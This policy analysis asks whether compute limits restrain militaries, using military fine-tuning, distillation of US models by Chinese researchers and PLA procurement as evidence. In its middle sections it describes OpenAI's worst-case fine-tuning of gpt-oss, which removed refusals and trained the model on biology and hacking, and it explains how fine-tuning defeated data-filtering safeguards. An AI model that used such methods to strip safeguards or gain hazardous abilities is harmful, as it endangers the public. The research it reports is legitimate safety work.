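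GPT-5 and EdgeRunner 20B received only the question, with no manual or further instructions. One sample question is about the steps a medic should take under an Army publication on field sanitation, identified by title and number. GPT-5 had to answer from memory, while EdgeRunner 20B had been trained on this kind of material.

Few organisations would use GPT-5 that way for such a question. EdgeRunner's own product lets a user select a document and get an answer that cites it, and the team's estimate of GPT-5's running costs assumes 2,000 tokens of retrieved text with every question. Given the right page, GPT-5 would probably make far fewer errors on mil-bench-5k, and EdgeRunner 20B would probably improve too. The published comparison doesn't show which would then score higher, so it establishes parity in remembering doctrine but provides little evidence about applying it.

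### More knowledge, no better reasoning

FitzGerald and colleagues do not report how gpt-oss-20b scored on the military tests before fine-tuning. Those scores are the most important missing numbers for the small-gains premise, because without them nobody can tell from the paper how much the training added. On the medic and cyber sets, where GPT-5 made few errors, the untuned model may already have scored nearly as well. A large gain is more plausible on mil-bench-5k, which depends on details that a general model is less likely to have learned.

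The team compared the fine-tuned model with the original on six public tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, each at three reasoning settings. The fine-tuned model tied in 17 of the 18 comparisons and lost one, on school arithmetic at low reasoning. Keeping those abilities intact took some care, since training on a narrow subject can easily damage a model's other abilities. But none of them improved significantly, as one would expect if the training mainly added facts.

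The team also tried to teach reasoning by having gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, write out a chain of reasoning for every training record. Each run that used these chains did worse than an otherwise identical run without them. In mathematics, though, small models have learned to solve new problems by training on a stronger model's reasoning. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that the simplest data worked best here because the goal was to add knowledge. Or gpt-oss-20b may have already reasoned well enough, and extra examples from a closely related model only interfered with that ability.

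Cheap training still requires expertise. In two otherwise similar runs, a tenfold higher learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) doubled the errors on mil-bench-5k and more than quadrupled them on combat arms. Small batches of data also disrupted the model's reasoning. The paper lists the settings that worked, so later contractors should be able to skip most of those 40 runs.

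Fine-tuning barely changed how often the starting model refused sensitive military questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found that EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of a set of legitimate but sensitive military questions, compared with 97.0% for gpt-oss-20b. They concluded that the long-term answer is a military model designed from the ground up. OpenAI separately stress-tested how much further a determined developer could push the same model family.

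### Follow-ups in 2026

No outside group appears to have published results for EdgeRunner 20B. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the company has since built a successor with the Army's AI Integration Center (AI2C), which began prototyping a system called CamoGPT in 2024. An AI2C engineer said in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that his team did not train models and only hosted open ones from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. He expected an Army-specific model to be much better at recognising Army acronyms and giving advice based on doctrine.

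The partners announced that model, EdgeRunner-Camo, in August 2026. Its training data included a record of soldiers' real questions, which no commercial lab has. According to *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, the partners analysed 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations containing 17.7 million messages. They removed personal information, questions unrelated to the military, and questions that needed outside tools or extra documents to answer. Answering the remaining questions again depended mostly on the model's own knowledge.

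Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* gives the main result, a reduction in errors of up to 37% on six new Army benchmarks. The 37% is the best of the six results, and the announcement leaves the details to a separate report. The partners created the benchmarks themselves, so the doubts about EdgeRunner's earlier tests apply here too. If the comparison is with the untuned starting model, a 37% cut would be a large gain on at least one kind of Army question, lowering an error rate of 30% to 19%, for example.

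The company has also built a tool that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reports that former operators trained it on actual military work. A test of doctrine would be a poor measure of such a tool. The US Army War College has proposed a benchmark closer to military work, based on its oral examination, in which faculty question a student and judge strategic thinking and communication as well as knowledge of the course.

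### Knowledge as a single task

EdgeRunner 20B is good evidence against the per-task version of the cap claim when the task is recalling military doctrine without documents. The model runs on a laptop and matched GPT-5, one of the best models of its day, on 5,000 questions, after training that took at most 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Larger general models do not automatically close a gap of this kind, because more pretraining helps little with facts that rarely appear in the training text. Developers could add those facts, but an army can add them sooner and can include documents that developers will never see.

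A military could also get around the limit without any training, by giving an untuned model a searchable library. Fine-tuning is most useful where searching is slow or unreliable, or where the user doesn't know enough to look up the right manual. Both methods give the model information that it lacks and the army already owns, and a limit on pretraining does not restrict that information.

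## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, and what missing pretraining data does

EdgeRunner AI wanted to add more knowledge of doctrine to the smaller gpt-oss model. OpenAI's researchers had already tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, to help the company decide whether to publish that model's weights. They had limited success, which is the best experimental evidence for the cap claim.

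### The developer as attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an adversary that had skilled engineers, strong RL software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They simulated this adversary by further training a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's most effective internal RL methods, focusing on biology and hacking.

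With that budget, the imagined adversary could spend roughly as much on adapting the model as the original training run cost in chip time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts that run at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about $4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The run was also small enough to be legal under many proposed limits. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed in the number format most training uses, so the run used at most about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which a treaty with a limit of 10^25 would have allowed.

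The team first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist tasks with a web browser. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are contest puzzles that require breaking into a program or system to find hidden text.

OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. On the biology tests, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

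### Biology improved, hacking barely did

Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long-form questions, the model went from zero to above the human experts' baseline, but it had scored zero only because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

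The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The other open models might have scored higher with the same malicious training, which they had not received.

On professional-level hacking challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the released one, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. In tests on five simulated networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints.

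The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it heavily for this kind of extended work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on a few hundred puzzles changed little. Distillation, in this case training on a stronger internal model's successful solutions, did not help either, although it had greatly extended what small models could do in mathematics.

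Repeated attempts would have helped more. The team extended a fitted curve to estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many failures would probably expose an intruder on a live network, but they matter much less to an agency looking for flaws in copies of open-source code on its own machines.

### How far the result reaches

gpt-oss had already gone through extensive RL, so the experiment measured how much another round improves a finished reasoning model. It did not measure the gain from post-training a base model, which the jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests can be very large. A military that downloads a recent open model also starts from a finished one, so the result applies well to its situation.

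The effort also had limits that a government would not face. METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR also says OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the imagined adversary, which include any large state. OpenAI has not disclosed which scores would count as High, so outsiders can't tell how far below that level the model scored.

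Wallace and colleagues list several limitations that may have reduced the model's performance. Their training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. A state cyber agency could at least use better data, since it has records of its own past operations. More puzzles of the same kind might still not have fixed the model's poor time management.

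This is good evidence for the relative version of the cap claim. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with RL techniques similar to o3's and then put extra work into two fields, but the model still did not clearly surpass o3. The evidence for a limit on any single task is weaker, because on SecureBio's biology tests, a model whose original training fit under a 10^25 limit roughly matched one of the strongest closed models of that spring.

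### Leaving knowledge out from the start

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology, so removing the data had made little visible difference, perhaps because so much biology data remained.

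In *Deep Ignorance*, published the same month, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data. One version of their filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms typical of research on dangerous pathogens, about 8% of the main collection. Another passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

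The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology that listed no answer options, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by training them on 24,453 relevant scientific documents for up to 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens in all. The models remained resistant to learning it throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

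But the test used very little compute. The whole attack took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual estimate, or eleven hours on a single A100 at full speed. It processed about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues write that this is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

They expect good data to be the harder thing to get. The dataset they used, including its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and it contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Assembling the truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. The expense and expertise required would stop many small groups, but $200,000 is a trivial sum for a defence ministry, which may also already employ people who know the subject.

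The resistance disappeared when the filtered models were given the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each, much as a search tool would, and the models did well. They no longer did when the team added a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals when a forbidden topic comes up. But that safeguard, like every other defence they tested, failed when the team combined the passages with fine-tuning.

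The models were small and had no instruction training, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A larger model might learn the missing material faster, or it might lack more of it.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Newer work suggests that filtering has a larger effect as models grow, at least at small sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford's filtering reduced ability in the removed subject more in larger models. They also think a developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently, though an adversary would find it quite expensive. A government with its own data and training staff looks more like the developer.

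Developers may be able to further increase the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and trained the model throughout pretraining to predict such text badly. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone for a 1-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* attack, which is a large assumption, that attack would take nine days on one chip instead of eleven hours.

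Models trained on DNA and proteins have given more discouraging results. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life out of its training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model's inner layers despite this filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so we don't know how much of the lost ability came back. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the weights are open and the data is public, filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them.

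*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) suggests that filtering may have worked in *Deep Ignorance* and failed in gpt-oss because of details in how each team did it. Developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure. The paper also says that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make the process laborious.

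What militaries can build from a base model therefore depends on what it has learned as well as its size. A rule that counts only FLOP does not control what the model learns in pretraining, and it leaves room to change that afterwards. Mid-training, which fits easily under a 10^25 FLOP limit, can use over 1,600 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues did.

### Why military documents are easier to teach

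Armies have had more success with fine-tuning than these experiments would suggest, probably largely because their starting models had already been trained on the basics. *Deep Ignorance* filtered out most writing on its subject, so an attacker had to train the model on the basics as well as the details. Developers have no comparable reason to remove military writing from their data. A general model's training data already covers brigades, tourniquets and radio relays, so fine-tuning only has to add the doctrine's particular terms, numbers and procedures.

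The training data also differed in quantity and form. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text, going through it twice. EdgeRunner 20B's final run probably processed about twenty times as many tokens, all in questions and answers much like those in its tests. Developers of such a model have the source documents and can keep generating new questions from them until the model learns the facts.

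Most important, EdgeRunner's fine-tuning aimed only at recall, and a manual contains the answers to questions about it. OpenAI's hacking model mainly lacked the ability to manage a long attempt, which no set of documents would have supplied. An army that wants an autonomous hacker or a campaign planner faces the same problem, and EdgeRunner's results give it little reason for optimism, because the fine-tuning did not improve the model's reasoning.

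### Later open models without any attack

Within a year, developers had released open models that could do the kind of hacking that the fine-tuned gpt-oss had failed at. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, and all 32 in one run out of ten. The network had no active defenders, and the comparison with gpt-oss is indirect because OpenAI used different networks. Even so, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack from start to finish unaided in OpenAI's tests.

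AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly finds that another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten months after o3. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches, both of which gpt-oss did badly, but it had no verified success on Irregular's hardest set. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

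The improvement extends well beyond security. Amazon (2026) tested models on programming tasks from its own businesses. Its open model Ergo solved 65%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 59%, and GPT-5.5, a leading closed model that spring, 55%. Wallace and colleagues had attributed gpt-oss's poor hacking to general weaknesses, so such broad progress probably accounts for much of what later open models can do.

Biology is harder to judge. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 the same four tests in April 2026, and on three of them it outscored every human expert who had taken them. On the fourth, the only expert to do better had answered just two questions. Closed models have clearly improved, but there appears to be no published result for a 2026 open model after worst-case fine-tuning like OpenAI's. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such fine-tuning a necessary step before any open release,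 because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model can do. AISI's figures for GLM-5.2 are also a lower bound, since its testers made no special effort to bring out the model's full ability.

An army that paid for the best possible version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for hacking in August 2025 would almost certainly have ended up with a weaker tool than one that waited a year and downloaded Kimi K3 for free. The small-gains premise predicts this result. The limit OpenAI found therefore constrained militaries only until some developer released a better starting model.

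## Chinese military researchers' distillation of US models

A military can also query a stronger model that it can't download and train a weaker one on the answers, which is called distillation. Chinese military researchers have published papers describing how they did this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If distillation works well, a small training run can give the weaker model much of what the stronger one gained from a very large run, so the military doesn't need a large run of its own.

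### From prompts to a trained student

A small project at the University of Notre Dame shows each step of distillation. Su and McMillan (*Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, 2023) wanted a tool that describes a piece of code in one sentence. GPT-3.5 could already do this, but many organisations refuse to send their code to an outside company. Su and McMillan therefore used GPT-3.5 as the teacher for a small open model that an organisation can run on its own machine.

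The researchers took 2.15 million methods (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from open-source Java projects and, in June 2023, had GPT-3.5 describe each one in a sentence. They threw out about 20,000 answers that were empty or not in English, then trained student models of several sizes on the pairs of code and description. They recommend the student with 350 million parameters, which runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. If each pair came to about 300 tokens, training it for one pass through the data took about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or a little over an hour on one A100 chip at full speed.

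The researchers also checked that GPT-3.5's descriptions of code were good enough to train on. Fifteen programmers compared them with descriptions written by the code's own developers and preferred GPT-3.5's in 80% of cases. Hiring people to write two million better descriptions would have cost much more than using GPT-3.5.

Filtering can remove wrong answers as well as blanks. Suppose a teacher solves each problem of some type 40% of the time, and the distiller asks for eight solutions to every problem and keeps only those that pass an automatic check. If the attempts are independent, at least one is right for 1 − 0.6^8, or about 98%, of the problems. The student then trains almost entirely on correct solutions and may become more reliable on the first try than its teacher. Where no program can check the answers, distillers have to use weaker filters, such as keeping the most common answer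 or having people correct the bad ones.

A teacher model can also grade a student model's outputs. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, DeepSeek effectively used Claude as a reward model, meaning that Claude's judgements served as the reward in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. This method could help train models for military tasks that no program can score, such as mission analysis.

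An older form of distillation copies probabilities instead of text. Google researchers developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. For each picture, the training program reduces

student's loss = −(the sum, over all labels, of *p*_teacher × ln *p*_student)

If the teacher model gives a picture a 70% chance of being a destroyer, 25% a frigate and 5% a fishing boat, the student model learns that the ship looks somewhat like a frigate. It could not learn this from the single label "destroyer". The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so researchers mostly use it to shrink models they already run themselves.

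### From copying style to copying reasoning

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style far more than its ability. Su and McMillan summarise that work as showing that such models are likely to struggle with prompts unlike those they trained on, so distillation is better suited to one narrow task than to copying everything the original model can do.

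Even on a narrow task, a distilled model can write fluently but inaccurately. One of Su and McMillan's examples is a method that runs a simulation up to a requested end time and reports an error if that time has already passed. The student trained on GPT-3.5's answers wrote a long, fluent description, but it wrongly said the error occurs when the requested time "is not found". A student trained on the developers' own comments wrote only "simulate the simulation".

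Reasoning models gave distillers better training data. Chatbots in 2023 often gave only a conclusion, but a student model trained on a reasoning model's output can learn the steps as well as the answer. In mathematics and programming, distillers can also check the final answers automatically and discard the reasoning that led to wrong ones.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the best-known demonstration, in the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first widely used reasoning model. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from a very large base model, DeepSeek-V3, using only RL. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long, and its score on AIME mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek trained R1 itself through a longer process that alternated RL with fine-tuning on selected answers.

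DeepSeek then compared two ways of improving a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy directly with RL and fine-tuned the other on R1's outputs.

| Test | Trained by RL | Trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of many | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
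| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled student scored higher on all five measures, with a 25.6-point lead on single attempts at AIME. It came within about 5 points of R1-Zero, which was built on a far larger base model. The result fits the later finding that distillation lets small models solve problems they had never solved, while plain RL rarely does.

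This was a single RL run on a single base model, and a better recipe might have narrowed the gap. Most of the tests are also in fields where answers are easy to check, so they don't overturn the 2023 finding for broad knowledge or judgement. Distillation moved ability from a large model to a small one very efficiently, but it required a large model to begin with, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that going further may still require stronger base models.

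### What the military researchers did

On 30 July 2026, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a study of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. A day later, Reuters published *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a review of more than 80 papers and patents. The two overlap heavily, so they should count as one body of evidence with a second check. According to the full Reuters article, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished, Cheung had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen further cases linked to the military.

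The clearest case comes from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in Beijing. MyJoyOnline calls it an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96. In *基于大模型知识蒸馏的代码摘要自动生成*, the unit's researchers 尤, 刘 and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5's outputs to train an open model with 350 million parameters to write one-sentence descriptions of code. Cheung quotes their finding that the open model's summaries did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision.

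The PLA unit's abstract describes the same problem, teacher model, method and model size as Su and McMillan's Notre Dame paper from two years earlier, in much the same words and order. The three measures of quality are also the same.

Su and McMillan had released their GPT-3.5 outputs as a public dataset, so the unit could have trained its model without querying OpenAI's models itself. The Reuters article describes the unit as using GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code. It seems unlikely that the unit sent secret code to an American company, since 尤 and colleagues say they built a local model because of that risk. The unit probably trained the student model on ordinary code and meant to run it on sensitive code inside military networks.

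The US Army fine-tuned open models for the same reason, and EdgeRunner's training data also came from language models. Both sides routinely use distillation, in this broad sense, to make training data.

Researchers at Xidian University came closer to copying a model's reasoning, in work with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. By Cheung's account of their 2024 paper, the researchers had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight responses to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and reported that training on the results greatly improved their own model. InstructGPT dates from 2022 and is much weaker than today's free models.

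Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content, which is closer to policing than to warfare. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of the three Claude models that Anthropic released in early 2024.

In two other cases in the Reuters article, researchers only compressed vision models. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and others at the Academy of Military Sciences put target recognition on tactical hardware. The article mentions no American teacher model in either case, and the older kind of distillation doesn't require one.

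### Old teachers and mostly narrow students

The papers are good evidence that military-linked researchers in China know how to distil models and have used American models to do it, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA can now do as a result.

Cheung estimates that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the experiments mostly used teacher models from 2023 and 2024, which were old by the time the papers appeared. Cheung concludes that the papers show the least that Chinese researchers can do today. That is a fair reading, and secret work may be well ahead of published work, but we can't estimate how far from the published cases. A unit that wants code summaries in late 2026 can download a model far better than GPT-3.5 and doesn't need to distil anything.

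Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models. Of the cases above with a named American teacher model, only Xidian's clearly involves reasoning. Unit 96941 copied one-sentence descriptions, and the North University of China generated examples for sorting text.

Other papers in Cheung's collection are about attacks on models. For example, researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology tested whether commands hidden in pictures of tanks and warships could mislead GPT-4o and Claude. A military could learn about weaknesses in American systems from such tests, but they don't involve training a student model. A survey from the Army Engineering University proposes using distillation to build attack tools, but such a proposal is far from a tool in service.

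In January 2026, researchers at the same university also published a paper on protecting models from being distilled through their public outputs, according to MyJoyOnline. They evidently expect rivals to want to copy Chinese models.

Cheung's broader evidence that Chinese companies distil American models includes a test by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Adversarial prompts led Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest distillation, but the web contains a lot of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote, so a model could also pick up the wrong name from ordinary pretraining data.

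Cheung concludes, in more modest terms than the study's title, that distillation of Western models plays an important part in Chinese AI but that its role is "not decisive". The study documents no system in military service whose abilities depend on distillation from an American model.

### Accusations against Chinese companies

Most of the political argument is about commercial labs, which distill models on a far larger scale than military researchers do. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described attempts to extract their models' abilities. Anthropic gave the most detail, attributing more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, according to Just Security, and concentrated on programming and tool use.

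If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens of useful text, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens. That is a very large amount for fine-tuning, about 10,000 tokens for each of EdgeRunner's 1.6 million training records. But developers pretrain frontier models on trillions of words, so the answers could replace only a small part of pretraining.

Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee much the same in April. Toner testified that strong evidence shows Chinese companies distil American models, and that distillation lets them speed up or skip some phases of development. But Toner said distillation works only as part of a larger training process and cannot be used to steal a whole model. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up, and warned against policies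 that assume their progress rests on theft alone.

The dispute escalated in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and the Trump administration alleged that the company had built it by distillation. Moonshot denied this and credited its own innovations. On 27 July, China's commerce ministry replied that the American position had no factual basis and applied a double standard, since many US companies also distil Chinese models. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported the reply in *媒体：中国军方利用美国AI模型训练国防系统* (2026). The complaint about double standards does not contradict the accusation, and it partly concedes that companies in both countries distil each other's models.

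China's foreign ministry, the PLA and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters about the military papers. Anthropic said that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and that distilled models may lose the original model's safeguards.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the strongest official claim so far. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot had denied.

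The agencies' description of distillation as "the core" is hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony. They wrote five months later and may have secret evidence that Toner lacked. But in public they argue that distillation must be central because the campaigns were so large and sophisticated. The scale of the campaigns shows that the companies thought the data was worth having, but not how good their models would have been without it. Only a comparison with a model trained without the American models' answers could show that. Just Security, which favours sanctions, also accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign added.

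Some details in the advisory also don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The list may cover later versions of DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek could not have used either American model to train the original R1, and both came out after the stated period.

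If DeepSeek did use answers from American models to train R1, then the Qwen model distilled from R1 in DeepSeek's comparison would have gained part of its skill indirectly from American models. Its trainers would not have needed to contact an American company. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring such data.

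### The student's dependence on its teacher

Distillation appeals to militaries because someone else has already done the expensive training run. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, which is a week's work for one A100 at full speed. Training it on 16 billion tokens would take 16 A100s a week. The student also needs a base model, which a military can download.

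Distillation therefore weakens the premise that further training adds only small gains, since a student can end up performing far better than its base model did. The premise is especially weak for single tasks, because a student that costs almost nothing to train can come close to a much stronger teacher on a narrow job such as summarising code. An army that needs only that job done has little reason to care what else its model can't do.

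General ability is harder to transfer. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than their teachers and that distillation does not make anyone independent of frontier AI. Tasks with easily checked answers can be an exception, because developers can filter the teacher's outputs for its rare successes, train the student on those, and then improve it further with reinforcement learning. But if neither model ever solves a problem, there is no correct answer to copy or reinforce.

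A limit on every frontier pretraining run would therefore still constrain militaries that distil. No stronger teacher models would appear, and student models could match the existing ones but would find it hard to go much beyond them by copying. Militaries could still improve their models through RL and better scaffolds, so the limit would restrict only what they gain from larger runs. It would also do little to preserve anyone's lead, because distillation would help those behind to catch up.

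A limit on one country's training runs would not constrain its models in the same way. If chip controls held Chinese runs to 10^25 FLOP while American labs went on to 10^27, Chinese developers could keep improving their models by distilling each new, better American model. Just Security argues that distillation undercuts the existing controls' purpose of preserving an American advantage in computing power.

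The restricted country would probably still trail the frontier. Its researchers cannot collect answers from a model until they have access to it, and they then have to train and test the student. They cannot distill a model that its developer keeps in-house, as Anthropic was doing with its strongest model in November 2026. Weak domestic base models would also limit how much the students could learn, unless a developer elsewhere published better weights. But the country's models can still improve as the frontier advances, so the restriction does not impose an absolute limit on them.

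Closing accounts would restore some of the limit, but only for closed models, and only for outputs that nobody has shared yet. The GPT-3.5 outputs from Notre Dame were free to download, and other researchers regularly publish similar collections. The US agencies' list of Moonshot's teacher models includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away and users can run on their own computers without an account.

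The teacher model also doesn't have to be American. Cheung finds that most of the Chinese research on distillation for public security seems to use Chinese models. For instance, engineers at a state-owned electronics group shrank a large security model to run inside street cameras that pick out faces in a crowd. As Chinese commercial models improve, military researchers will have good domestic teacher models even if American companies restrict access to theirs, and for many purposes they can use the Chinese models without distilling them.

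## The Chinese military's purchases of DeepSeek and Qwen, and the lag behind the frontier

PLA units can also skip distillation and ask a supplier for a finished Chinese model. They publish many of these requests, and some name the model, the job and the chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of AI-related notices from the previous three years. They wrote it for CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Toner leads, and promised a fuller study of the PLA's language-model purchases, which does not appear to have come out yet.

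In November, a joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China added more notices. The report is mainly about American companies that use Chinese models, but the investigators also reviewed military purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes what they found in those records.

| Date of notice | Model | Task | Hardware or setting | Source |
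|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM, from the Beijing company Zhipu | Office use, with local adaptation | Military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | Cyber range in Anhui Province | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling | 16 Nvidia H100s | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis, image comparison | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |
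| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Command information system | Servers able to support both | IANS |
| May, probably 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building agents | Internal network with no internet access | IANS |
| July, probably 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions | Local machines | IANS |

Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles and to work with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

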